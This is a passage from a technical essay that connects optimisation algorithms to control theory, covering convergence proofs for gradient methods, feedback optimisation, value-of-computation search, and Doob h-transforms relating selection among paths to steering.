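| 1.1 | −1.2 | 8.8, −1.76, 10.91 |

The error shrinks if $|1-2\alpha| < 1$, that is, if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For any quadratic whose gradient changes by $L$ per unit of $x$ (its curvature, here 2), the range is $0 < \alpha < 2/L$. The step size acts as the controller's gain, and raising it too far makes the loop unstable.

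Gradient descent repeatedly measures the gradient, computes a correction and applies it. This search therefore has the same mechanism as feedback control, as well as the same behaviour.

### Proving convergence with robust control

The calculation above used the exact function, but often the user knows only roughly how curved the function is, and the program gets the gradient at one candidate at a time. Engineers face a similar problem with plants whose parts vary, and they developed robust control to prove that one controller works for every plant within certain bounds.

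Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, apply this theory to optimisation. They write each algorithm as a known linear system in a feedback loop with the gradient, assuming only that the function's curvature lies between $m$ and $L$. They then replace the gradient with an inequality that the gradient of every such function satisfies. If the loop converges for all signals that obey the inequality, it also converges for the actual function.

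For gradient descent, with error $e$ and gradient $g$, the inequality is

$$(g - me)\cdot(Le - g) \ge 0.$$

In one dimension, this just says that $g$ lies between $me$ and $Le$. Suppose the curvature is between 1 and 3 and the step size is 0.5. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

$$\left|e - \tfrac12 g\right|^2 = \tfrac14|e|^2 - \tfrac14\,(g - e)\cdot(3e - g).$$

The left side is the squared error after the step. By the inequality, the last term can only reduce it, so every step at least halves the error, in any number of dimensions. In general, each step multiplies the error by at most the larger of $|1-\alpha m|$ and $|1-\alpha L|$. The proof still holds if the function changes between steps, as long as its curvature stays within the bounds and its lowest point doesn't move.

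The same approach shows how much measurement error an algorithm can tolerate. The step size $2/(L+m)$ gives the best guaranteed rate, but Lessard and colleagues found that gradient errors of just 1% can make the method unstable once $L/m$ exceeds 100. Above that ratio, the step size is within 1% of the stability limit of $2/L$, so overestimating the gradient by 1% pushes the effective step size past the limit. A step size of $1/L$ has a slower guaranteed rate but tolerates errors of 50%.

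Lessard and colleagues also found a fault in Boris Polyak's popular heavy-ball method. This method adds momentum by repeating a fraction of the previous step. On quadratic functions with $L/m = 25$, the best settings eventually cut the error by about a third per step, compared with about 8% for gradient descent in the worst case. But for functions that are not quadratic, the analysis could not guarantee convergence for ratios above about 18. Guided by this result, they built a counterexample, a function with its lowest point at 0, a curvature of 1 between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, and a curvature of 25 everywhere else. Starting from 3.3, the method never converges and ends up cycling through about 2.12, 0.65 and −1.80.

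Control theory also explains why heavy-ball is as fast as it is on quadratics. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tannenbaum's Gain-Margin Optimization Meets Polyak's Heavy-Ball Algorithm*, treat the unknown curvature as an unknown gain in the loop. Finding the fastest algorithm then becomes a matter of finding the controller that stays stable over the widest range of gains, a problem that Allen Tannenbaum had solved for control engineers. With $\kappa = L/m$, the solution shows that no method of this kind can guarantee to multiply the error by less than

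$$\frac{\sqrt\kappa - 1}{\sqrt\kappa + 1}$$

per step in the long run, which is heavy-ball's rate. Varying the settings on a repeating schedule does not help. The obstacle is a delay, since the program must choose a candidate before it can measure the gradient there. Implicit methods, which solve an equation for a candidate that already takes its own gradient into account, avoid the delay and can converge faster.

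Treating algorithms as controllers does more than rename them, because it has revealed a failure and a speed limit that follow from the structure of the loop. By contrast, the cost $(u+kx)^2$, which made a controller look like a ranker, gave an analyst no information beyond what was already in the control law.

### Models inside algorithms

Gradient descent would not work without its integrator. Suppose a program shrinks its candidate by 10% before each correction:

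$$x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k - 0.4\cdot 2(x_k - 4).$$

The candidate settles at about 3.56, where the shrinkage and the correction cancel, much as the smooth thermostat settled at 13.5 degrees instead of 15. To stay at 4, the program has to keep its candidate there when the gradient is zero. To work for other functions too, it must be able to hold any value at which the gradient is zero.

*Structure, Analysis, and Synthesis of First-Order Algorithms* (Miller, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for first-order methods, which use gradients but no higher derivatives. The theorem covers methods that are linear apart from the gradients and whose settings stay fixed during a run, applied to problems with a single best solution. If such a method converges for every problem in the class, it splits into an internal model and a core that holds its adjustable settings. When the method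 reads the gradients directly, the internal model is an integrator. When the readings travel over a network with delays or crosstalk, the network determines the required model. A method that fails the underlying condition also fails to converge on some quadratic problem.

This is the internal model principle for regulators, with the unknown lowest point in place of the disturbance. An integrator models a constant, so gradient descent is suited to a lowest point that stays still. If the lowest point of $(x-4)^2$ starts moving to the right by 0.1 per step, gradient descent with a step size of 0.4 ends up following 0.125 behind it. A second running total removes the lag:

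$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.4\,g_k + w_k, \qquad w_{k+1} = w_k - 0.1\,g_k.$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient, and $w$ keeps growing until the gradient is zero. By then $w$ equals 0.1, the speed of the target.

Bianchin and Van Scoy (2024) proved in *The Internal Model Principle of Time-Varying Optimization* that a method can follow the moving lowest point of a function with no lasting error only if its internal state reproduces the law by which the function changes, possibly in different coordinates. The theorem covers continuous-time methods and functions that change smoothly, within bounds, according to a fixed law. It assumes that the method is stable when nothing is changing and that the gradient readings reveal the relevant changes. The designer must know the law, for example that the lowest point swings back and forth once a minute, but need not know where in the swing it begins.

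Bianchin and Van Scoy show that a small error in the model leaves a limited tracking error when the target is constant. But if the target moves away at a steady speed, a slight leak in both running totals makes the lag grow without limit.

They also explain how to build a method that tracks the moving lowest point exactly. The method estimates the changing parameter from the gradient readings, then applies a formula that gives the lowest point for each value of that parameter. It searches less than gradient descent does, because the designer has already solved every version of the problem and the method only has to identify the current one from the readings.

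Tracking the lowest point of a more complicated function can require a larger model. *Convex Synthesis of First-Order Methods for Time-Varying Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (Van Scoy and Bianchin, 2026) works in discrete steps and lets the function depend nonlinearly on a changing parameter. If the parameter repeats every six steps, the lowest point's motion may also contain a constant part and parts that repeat every three and every two steps, so the method needs a model of all four. A method that is faster on fixed problems can also be worse at tracking. In the paper's simulations, an accelerated method's tracking worsened relative to that of plain gradient descent as the motion became more complex.

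The models in these theorems describe how the best candidate moves. They need not include a score for any other candidate.

### Running the update on a physical system

The update can also run on a real plant, an approach called feedback optimisation. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and contrasts it with the usual practice of solving a problem on a computer and then applying the solution, which is open-loop control.

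Suppose an engineer wants a room near 65°F without using too much fuel. Let $y$ be the temperature at which the room settles, in degrees above 61°F, so that the target is 4. Each unit of heat $u$ adds one degree and the weather adds $d$, so $y = u + d$. The engineer wants to minimise $(y-4)^2 + u^2$. The forecast is $d = 0$, for which the best setting is $u = 2$. If the day turns out sunny and $d$ is 2, that setting gives a value of 4, whereas $u = 1$ would give 2.

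A feedback version adjusts the heat using the thermometer:

$$u_{k+1} = u_k - 0.2\,\big[\,2(y_k - 4) + 2u_k\,\big].$$

Starting from 2, the setting moves to 1.2, then 1.04, and so on toward 1. The controller needs no forecast of the sun's effect, because $y_k$ already includes it, but it still needs a model of how strongly the heat affects the temperature. This sensitivity, which is 1 here, multiplies the first term in the brackets. If the engineer wrongly took it to be 2, the setting would converge to 1.33, with an objective value of 2.22.

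Unlike a thermostat, this controller has no target temperature. It settles at 64°F because the cost includes fuel, and it would settle at a different temperature on a colder day. It makes the trade-off that a heating engineer would otherwise make when choosing a thermostat setting.

Hauswirth and colleagues' main application is the electricity grid. The inputs are the generators' outputs, the disturbance is customers' consumption, and the cost is that of generating power. A computer solving this problem has to handle the nonlinear equations for how power flows through the lines. The grid satisfies those equations whatever the generators' outputs are, so a controller that measures the flows doesn't have to solve them.

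A plant also takes time to respond. In one example, the cost is $(y^2-1)^2$, which is lowest at both −1 and 1, and the plant oscillates before it settles. From the chosen starting point, continuous gradient descent goes to 1 on a computer, but on the plant it reaches 1, reaches −1 or diverges, depending on the controller's gain. Near either minimum, a standard stability test requires a gain below $\tfrac14$, while the computer version has no such limit. The usual remedy is to adjust the input much more slowly than the plant settles.

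In *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments*, Bianchin and Van Scoy (2025) remove the need for this slowness by designing the stabilising and optimising parts of the controller together. They also extend their earlier theorem to plants, and find that existing feedback optimisation methods track the optimum exactly only if the disturbances are constant. One of their examples is a two-wheeled balancing robot that can sense how fast it is tilting but not how far. A controller that drives the sensor reading to zero can leave the robot leaning, because the reading is zero at any constant tilt. Their controller estimates the tilt and brings the robot upright.

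The heating system is certainly controlling the house. Like a search, it also tries settings and moves toward a good one that nobody specified in advance. But Demski's description of selection fits the update only when it runs on a computer, because in the house people have to live with every setting it tries. The same update rule can therefore serve as part of a search or as a controller, depending on what it acts on.

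### What the loop leaves out

Hauswirth and colleagues' controller comes to rest where the gradient of the cost is zero. If the function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, every such point is a lowest point. Otherwise it may not be. Bianchin and Van Scoy's first paper includes a function that is approximately

$$f(x) = (x^2 - 1)^2 + 1.54x.$$

The function has its lowest point at about $x = -1.15$, where its value is −1.67. It is also flat at about $x = 0.58$, where its value is 1.33. With small enough steps, gradient descent from $x = 2$ slows down as it approaches this flat point and never gets past it, even though the function is lower just to the left.

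A program that had evaluated $x = -1$, where the value is −1.54, could use that value to identify the shelf as a poor choice. Gradient descent can't make this comparison, because it keeps only its current candidate and uses only the slope there. The heavy-ball method stores two candidates, but it uses the difference between them as a velocity and never chooses between them. Selection requires keeping the better candidates, and plain gradient descent has no step for this. For example, with a step size of 1.1 on $(x-4)^2$, it replaces every candidate with a worse one.

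That makes gradient descent a weak test of whether selection reduces to control. A version that can reject a step is a better test. Suppose a program starts from 0 on $(x-4)^2$ and tries a step size of 1.1. The new candidate, 8.8, scores 23.04, worse than the starting score of 16, so the program goes back to 0 and halves the step size. The next candidate, 4.4, scores 0.16, and the program keeps it. This program does compare candidates and keep the better one. Lessard and colleagues left such methods to future work, suggesting that adaptive control might be used to determine when they are stable. Miller and colleagues' theorem requires fixed settings, so it does not cover them either.

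Many searches have no gradient. The van-route program, for example, has no gradient to follow when it chooses which two towns to swap. Describing it as a controller would require a different measured error and a different rule for correcting it.

A controller on a physical system cannot reject a step in the same way. Suppose the heat is off on the sunny day and the controller takes too large a step, to $u = 2.4$. Once the room settles, the cost has risen from 4 to 5.92. The controller can turn the heat down again, but it has already burned the fuel, and the walls are warmer than when the trial began. On an electricity grid, a bad trial could do far more harm. Hauswirth and colleagues distinguish limits that a system can exceed for a while, such as the temperature of a power line, from limits that would cause immediate collapse if exceeded even once. A program can score a setting that breaks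 the second kind of limit and then discard it, but a controller must never apply such a setting.

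## Search as a decision about what to evaluate next

The van-route program has no gradient to follow, but it can use the lengths it has found so far to steer its choice of which route to measure next. Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that a powerful search is generally good at choosing what to evaluate next, and that this is a controller's skill. Each choice matters because each evaluation uses computing time that the program can't get back, so it can't backtrack and has only one attempt at hitting a narrow target. Within the search for a short route, the controller's task is to find one quickly.

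Demski also considers what happens as evaluating a route takes fewer or more resources. If it takes none, the program can measure every route and output the shortest, with no skill in choosing. If the resources needed go to infinity, the program can't measure any route, so it has to output one and try to make it a good one, which Demski regards as pure control.

Here the feedback loop changes the program's information about the candidates, rather than moving a candidate as it does in gradient descent. The argument therefore also applies to searches without gradients.

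### Paying for a test

In 1968, J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed that choosing computations is a decision problem in its own right. Good wanted to use the idea to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later turned it into a problem with many steps, and Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, gave it the following form.

A state is the list of results so far, which determines what the program should believe about its options. In each state, the program can run another computation at a cost of $c$, or stop. Stopping commits it to the option $i$ with the highest expected value, $\mu_i$. If the program stops after $N$ computations, in state $S_N$, its policy scores

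$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\Big].$$

The value of a computation is the expected gain from running it and then continuing in the best possible way, compared with stopping now.

Suppose the van can take the main road, which takes 60 minutes, or go through town, which takes 50 or 80 minutes with equal probability. The town route takes 65 minutes on average, so a program that stops now sends the van down the main road. A traffic simulation would reveal the town route's actual time. The van would then go through town if that took 50 minutes and take the main road otherwise, so the journey would take 55 minutes on average, five fewer than without the simulation. The simulation is worth running if the van has to wait two minutes for the result, but not if it has to wait six. If the town route took either 61 or 69 minutes, the simulation would save no time, because the van would take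 the main road whatever the result.

Now suppose the program only has quick simulations that are right two times in three. One favourable result lowers the expected time through town to 60 minutes, the same as the main road, so running a single simulation can't save any time. A second favourable result raises the probability of the 50-minute journey to 80% and lowers the expected time to 56 minutes. The program could therefore run one simulation, and a second only if the first is favourable. Both are favourable with probability 5/18, so this plan saves about 1.1 minutes of travel on average. It uses an average of one and a half simulations, so it is worthwhile if each takes half a minute.

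A program that values each computation as if it were the last would stop at once in this case. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy and prove that it can stop too early but never continues when the optimal policy would stop. They also prove that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. For the quick simulations, this limit is five minutes divided by half a minute, or ten. A particular run can last much longer if favourable and unfavourable results keep cancelling out.

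### Tree search and Bayesian optimisation

A program that plays Go by Monte Carlo tree search simulates thousands of games from the current position before it makes a move. Each simulation is a computation, and making the move is stopping. Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, extends the framework to every finite procedure whose internal steps matter only through their cost and the final output. (This excludes a gambler learning which slot machine pays best, because each pull also wins or loses money.)

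A simulated game is therefore worth running only if it could help change the move, directly or by making some later computation useful. The popular algorithm UCT uses a simpler rule. At each position in the tree, it follows the branch with the highest

$$\hat Q + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa \ln N}{2n}},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the branch's average result, $n$ is how often the program has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, and $\kappa$ sets the weight on exploration. Take $\kappa = 2$ and a position with 100 visits. A branch with an average of 0.6 after 90 tries scores 0.83, while one with an average of 0.3 after ten tries scores 0.98 and gets the next simulation.

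Tuisov derives this rule from the value of a computation through a series of approximations. The rule is based on which branch is best at the current position instead of which move the program will finally make, and it uses an optimistic estimate of each branch instead of the expected improvement. It also leaves out the probability that a change deep in the tree will affect the move at the top.

Hay and colleagues had already objected that UCT takes its rule for choosing simulations from slot-machine problems, which don't include a decision about when to stop. At the top of the tree, they replaced this rule with an estimate of how much further simulations could improve the move, and they let the program save unused simulations for later moves. On a 9-by-9 Go board with 10,000 simulations per move, their version won 64% of its games against UCT. Treating search as a series of decisions about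 what to compute can therefore improve it, much as robust control improved the analysis of gradient methods.

Tuisov also applies the framework to A\*, a standard algorithm for finding paths. A\* extends the partial path with the lowest $g + h$, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ an estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose the program already has a complete path of cost $U$, and the best path through partial path $n$ costs $X_n$. Finding $X_n$ would then improve the answer by an average of

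$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U - X_n,\,0)\big].$$

If $X_n$ equals $g + wh$ plus an error with the same distribution for every partial path, this is greatest where $g + wh$ is lowest. Setting $w = 1$ gives A\*'s order. The derivation assumes that one step reveals the best way to complete a path, which is rarely true.

The same quantity, called expected improvement, is common in Bayesian optimisation, a method for searches where each evaluation is expensive, such as building and testing a new design. The method fits a probability model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. Suppose the best heating system built so far burns 50 litres of fuel a day. Design P would burn 48 or 52 litres with equal probability, and design Q would burn 40 or 70. Testing P improves the best result by one litre on average, and testing Q by five. The method therefore tests Q first, although Q would be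 the worse design to install untested because it would burn more fuel on average.

The results that guide such a search need not be new information from outside the program, like a thermometer reading. A path-finding program with a complete map computes them from facts it already has. Klimenko, Kurniawati and Gallagher (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search*, point out that standard probability theory treats such results as already known. They avoid this by giving the program only certain features of each position, so that it is uncertain which of many possible problems it is solving. The loop is then a control loop in the usual mathematical sense, with the program's partial search tree as its state.

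### Information and its value

Tuisov proves that choosing the evaluation that reveals the most information is the same as maximising the myopic value of computation if the final output is a probability forecast and the loss is logarithmic. Logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. The expected loss of the best forecast is then the entropy, so a computation lowers the expected loss by exactly the information it provides.

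When the program has to choose an action, the most informative check can be much less useful than another. Suppose the van must take one of two side streets, and each is equally likely to be a minute quicker than the other. A bridge also has a 10% chance of being closed, and guessing wrongly about it adds an hour whether it is open or closed. Checking the side streets gives one bit of information and saves half a minute on average. Checking the bridge gives 0.47 bits and saves six minutes. A program that can make only one check and maximises information would check the side streets, saving a twelfth of the time it could have saved. Tuisov proves that this fraction can be as small as one likes.

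The amount of information a computation provides limits its value. If the largest possible loss is $L_{\max}$ and the result provides $I$ nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the computation's myopic value is at most $L_{\max}\sqrt{I/2}$. When the worst mistake wastes an hour, a test that provides 0.02 nats can save at most six minutes on average.

### Finding one item among 1,024

Any search that fits Tuisov's conditions can be written as a policy for choosing computations, though he says he deliberately does not present this as a theorem. A program that measures routes in alphabetical order and outputs the shortest also has such a policy, but it ignores every result until the end. Writing a search in this form therefore does not show that its results influence what it evaluates next. The reward for obedience was uninformative in much the same way, because it made every controller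 optimal.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 boxes. If the only test is to open a box, finding the prize takes an average of 512.5 tests in any fixed order. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) describes a proof that no method can do better on average, even if it uses earlier results to choose the next box. Until the search succeeds, every result is the same "no", so such a method still follows a fixed list.

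If the boxes are numbered and we can ask "is the prize above box $m$?", asking about the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so ten questions are enough. This search is steered by its results, since each answer determines the next $m$, and that makes it far faster. Ten such questions chosen in advance would divide the boxes into only eleven groups of about 93.

An efficient search doesn't always need to choose each question based on earlier answers, though. If each question can be about any set of boxes, ten questions chosen in advance are enough. With the boxes numbered in binary from 0000000000 to 1111111111, each question is whether a particular digit of the target box's number is a 1.

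Doerr describes a less obvious case, in which the task is to find a hidden string of $n$ binary digits and each guess's score is the number of matching digits. A simple steered search flips one digit at a time, keeps the better string, and needs at most $n+1$ guesses. But about $2n/\log_2 n$ random guesses, all chosen in advance, are very likely to determine the answer when $n$ is large. For 1,000 digits, the formula gives about 200. Each score provides so little information that any method needs at least about $n/\log_2 n$ guesses, so steering could at most roughly halve the number of guesses.

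Using earlier results to choose the next evaluation also has limited value in some searches over continuous quantities. Suppose a program can measure an unknown function at ten points between 0 and 1, and the function's slope is never steeper than 1. If the points are at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the lowest measurement is within 0.05 of the function's true minimum. An adaptive program can't guarantee a smaller error. If every measurement is zero, it has no basis for guessing which gap might contain a dip, so it may as well have fixed its points beforehand.

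Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, discuss a general version of this argument. It applies to classes of functions that are convex (the average of any two members is also a member) and symmetric (the negative of any member is also a member). *Randomized versus deterministic optimization for convex and symmetric input classes* (2026) explains that choosing all the points in advance at most doubles the worst-case error in finding the minimum of such a function. Even in Bayesian optimisation, points fixed in advance come close to the best possible worst-case guarantee for some common models, according to *Lower Bounds on the Worst-Case Complexity of Efficient Global Optimization* (2022).

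These results concern the worst case. If the function varies randomly, like the path of a drifting particle, using earlier results to choose each evaluation helps a great deal. *Average performance of a class of adaptive algorithms for global optimization* describes adaptive methods whose error shrinks almost in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ evaluations, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for earlier non-adaptive ones. Quadrupling the number of evaluations then cuts the error almost to a quarter instead of a half. Novak, in *On the power of adaption*, stresses that even a small change in the assumptions about the problem can reverse the conclusion about whether adapting helps. Krieg and Ullrich add that if adaptive methods clearly perform better in practice, the class of functions was probably a poor description of the application.

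Keeping the best candidate so far is feedback in hill climbing but not in random search, so it does not show that all search is control. A hill-climbing program makes each new candidate by changing the one it kept, so the kept candidate affects the next trial, and the trial's result affects which candidate it keeps. When a program tries a hundred random routes and keeps the shortest, each result can change which route it keeps but not which routes it tries. If an engineer deleted its record after fifty routes, it would still try the same fifty afterwards.

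Stopping is more like feedback, because finding the prize in a box changes what happens next by ending the search. But a program that always evaluates a hundred routes lacks even this feedback, and it is still a selection process. So not every search is steered toward good candidates, although many of the best searches are.

### Ending the regress

Doerr's counts leave out the work of deciding what to test. Suppose a program must find the largest group among 100 people who all know one another. It can query every pair, which takes 4,950 queries, then work out the answer and submit it as query 4,951. This is a low count by Doerr's measure, but no known method can work out the answer quickly in every case as the number of people grows.

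If choosing what to evaluate next is hard, the controller inside the search may need a search of its own. Demski points out that the controller could model the candidates' scores and search that model for a good candidate to evaluate next. This inner search also has to choose what to evaluate, so it could contain another controller with its own search.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues ran into this regress when they studied an agent that must decide at each moment whether to act or keep planning, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They prove that making this decision optimally is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. It is still appreciably harder, though, so the agent would also have to decide how long to spend deciding, and so on. They stop the regress by assuming that the agent will never plan again after one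 more step of planning. The assumption is false, since the agent faces the same choice at the next step, but it keeps the calculation short.

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each search step as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption is untenable in general, but their Othello program soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, instead estimate the value of a computation with a weighted sum of its myopic value, two measures of what perfect information would be worth, and its cost. They set the weights in advance by Bayesian optimisation. In their simplest test, where a program decides when to stop gathering evidence, the resulting rule scored at most 5.2% below the exact optimum.

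Recent AI systems differ in how much effort they put into this choice. *DeepJEPA* (2026) keeps refining its prediction for each candidate plan while a learned estimate of the gain stays above a threshold. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) makes choosing what to do next an explicit task for an AI agent, which improved results with three models on four benchmarks. It concludes that in long runs this decision "becomes work in its own right". However many levels a program has, one must run without another level choosing its steps.

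The rule for choosing what to evaluate next can either compare options or calculate its choice directly. UCT scores each branch and takes the highest, so the controller inside the search is itself a small selector. When a program halves the range of boxes, the controller inside the search ranks nothing. It calculates the midpoint from the two ends of the range, as a thermostat's control law calculates an action from an error.

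### Ranking computations instead of candidates

A candidate's own score and the value of evaluating it are different things. Once the program has measured an excellent route exactly, measuring it again is worth nothing, while an untested route that is probably bad may be well worth measuring. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the value of a test also depends on the other options. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. A test costs 0.2 and reveals one option's exact value. There is also a third option whose value is already known. If the program continues in the best way after its first step, its expected scores are:

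| Value of the third option | Stop now | Test option 1 first | Test option 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Raising the third option's value reverses the order of the two tests, even though options 1 and 2 haven't changed. A route's length, by contrast, doesn't depend on which other routes are on the list. In this respect, deciding what to evaluate next resembles Demski's control, where each choice changes how good later ones are, though the candidates themselves still behave as they do in selection.

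The formula for a policy's score also includes a final comparison of the candidates' merits, $\max_i \mu_i(S_N)$. A controller can decide what the program learns before this comparison, but the comparison itself is selection. Describing the search as a controller of its own evaluations therefore adds an account of how it uses its time, but does not remove the step in which it selects a candidate.

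Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power depends on the result of a search, regardless of how the search is steered. Finding the one prize among 1,024 boxes scores 10 bits, whether the program opens the boxes in a fixed order or repeatedly halves the range. Steering changes only the number of tests. To judge how well the controller inside the search has done, we have to decide how many tests the search would have taken without it. The thermostat raised the same problem of choosing a default.

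## Turning selection among paths into steering, and back

The default is easy to choose when a process's ordinary probabilities are already known. Suppose a counter starts at zero and takes four steps, each up or down by one on the toss of a fair coin, and we want it to finish at +2. It has to go up three times and down once. Four of the sixteen possible paths do so, because the down step can be any of the four.

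Selection is one way to get such a path. A program repeatedly runs the counter from zero and keeps the first run that finishes at +2, which takes four runs on average. All sixteen paths are equally likely, so the run it keeps is equally likely to follow any of the four that finish at +2.

The program could instead steer a single run by changing the odds of each step. It steps up with probability

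$$\frac{\text{ups still needed}}{\text{steps left}},$$

which starts at 3/4. After a step up, the counter needs two more ups in three steps, so the probability is 2/3. After a step down, it needs three in three, so every remaining step is up. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, up, up, down | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
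| up, up, down, up | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| up, down, up, up | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| down, up, up, up | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

The two methods also amount to the same number of bits. Keeping a quarter of the paths counts as 2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The usual measure of steering is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how much likelier steering makes the path that the counter takes, averaged over runs. Steering raises the probability of each successful path from 1/16 to 1/4, a factor of four, so it also counts as 2 bits.

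Not every way of reaching the target is this cheap. A counter that always goes up, up, up and down also finishes at +2, but it turns a path with probability 1/16 into a certainty, which costs 4 bits. For any steering that always succeeds,

$$\text{cost} = \log_2\frac{1}{\text{unsteered chance of success}} + \text{KL divergence from the selected paths}.$$

The last term is zero only if steering and selection give every path the same probability, so 2 bits is the minimum. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025) makes the general point that, of all the ways to force a process to meet a condition, the one that reproduces the selected paths changes the process least.

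Steering saves far more runs when success is rare. A counter that takes 100 fair steps finishes at +60 about once in 2.4 billion runs. A steered counter gets there in one run, starting with an 80% chance of stepping up. In *Generating discrete-time constrained random walks and Lévy flights*, De Bruyne, Majumdar and Schehr (2021) call keeping only successful runs "rather wasteful and inefficient" and derive the steered step probabilities for many kinds of random walk. To test the rule for the up-or-down walk, they generated 100,000 walks of 100 steps that had to return to zero, and the positions after 75 steps matched the theory.

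### Doob's h-transform

The general rule is due to the mathematician Joseph Doob. Let $h(x,t)$ be the chance that the unsteered process will succeed if it is in state $x$ at time $t$. If the process ordinarily moves from $x$ to $y$ with probability $W_t(x\to y)$, the steered process moves there with probability

$$\hat W_t(x\to y) = W_t(x\to y)\,\frac{h(y,t+1)}{h(x,t)}.$$

According to *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021), for these probabilities to add up to one, the current value of $h$ must equal the average of $h$ after the next step, which is always true when $h$ is the chance of success.

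For the counter, $h$ is 1/4 at the start. A step up leaves it needing two ups in three steps, which has a chance of 3/8, and a step down leaves it needing three in three, a chance of 1/8. The first step is therefore up with probability

$$\frac12\times\frac{3/8}{1/4} = \frac34.$$

Along a whole path, the bottom of each fraction cancels the top of the one before, leaving $h$ at the end divided by $h$ at the start. At the end, $h$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the rule makes every successful path four times as likely and eliminates the rest. Throwing away the failures has the same effect, so the two methods agree for any process whose next step depends only on its current state and the time.

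Doob was originally interested in processes that leave a region through a chosen part of its boundary, according to *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014). For example, suppose a gambler bets £1 at a time on fair tosses until the money runs out or reaches £10. With £$x$, the chance of reaching £10 is $x/10$, so a gambler steered to £10 wins the next bet with probability $(x+1)/2x$. That is 3/4 with £2 left and a certainty with £1 left. The formula doesn't contain the target, so a gambler steered to £1,000 would win each bet with the same probabilities, and an observer could not tell the two targets apart until the gambler reached £10. Someone selecting among unsteered runs that start with £2 would see the difference immediately, because they would keep one run in 500 for the £1,000 target instead of one in five.

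Some processes drift and jitter continuously instead of moving in steps. *Conditioning on the Future* (2026) shows that the transform leaves the jitter of such a process alone and only adds a drift toward states with a higher chance of success. If a jittering particle must return to zero at time $T$, the added drift is

$$-\frac{x}{T-t}.$$

This is a feedback law like the smooth thermostat's, with a gain that rises as time runs out. A particle two units away drifts back at 0.2 units per second with ten seconds left, and at 2 units per second with one second left.

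An exact return has probability zero, so a selector would wait forever and need infinitely many bits. Steering has the same problem. *A class of stochastic control problems with state constraints* (2026) points out that the usual quadratic penalty on control is infinite for this drift. Accepting any finish within a small distance of zero makes both the number of bits and the penalty finite.

### Costs instead of success and failure

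Most controllers have to keep a cost low instead of meeting a yes-or-no condition. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, extends the method to such problems. His agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and pays a cost $q(x)$ for being in state $x$ plus the KL divergence between its chosen probabilities and the ordinary ones. (He uses natural logarithms, so the divergence is in nats.)

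In his simplest example, an agent can bias a fair coin, and heads costs 1 while tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average, and forcing it to show tails costs 0.69. The best choice is to make heads come up 27% of the time, which costs 0.38 in total.

A selector can produce heads the same 27% of the time. It tosses the fair coin, always accepts tails, and accepts heads with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. If it rejects a toss, it tosses again. (The van-route program used the same kind of rule to decide whether to keep a longer route.) The selector accepts 68.4% of tosses, and $-\ln 0.684$ is about 0.38, the lowest cost that the steering agent can achieve.

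Over many steps, let $v(x)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $x$, and let $z(x) = e^{-v(x)}$. Todorov proves that the best probability of moving to each state is proportional to the ordinary probability of that move times the state's $z$, so $z$ takes the place of $h$. The steered process then takes each path with probability proportional to the path's ordinary probability times $e^{-\text{cost}}$, where the cost is the sum of $q$ along the path. A selector that accepted completed runs of the ordinary process with probability $e^{-\text{cost}}$ would produce the same distribution over paths.

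If success carries no penalty and failure carries an infinite one, $z$ equals $h$. With a finite penalty, the best steering sometimes lets the process fail. For example, if the penalty for finishing anywhere but +2 is 3 nats, the best-steered counter finishes at +2 only 87% of the time. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the best-controlled paths are not the successful ones that a selector would keep, although an analyst can still work out the right $h$ from the solution.

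An analyst who knows the ordinary probabilities can also run Todorov's formula backwards, as Todorov does to infer costs from observed behaviour. The steered counter's first step is three times as likely to be up as down, so success must be three times as likely after a step up as after a step down. The analyst thus learns something about a step the counter may not have taken, whereas the ranking implied by a fixed feedback law only restated the law. But the analyst has to know that the controller makes this particular trade-off. An analyst who applied the formula to the counter that always goes up, up, up and down would wrongly conclude that success was impossible after a first step down.

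### Selecting in simulation, steering in reality

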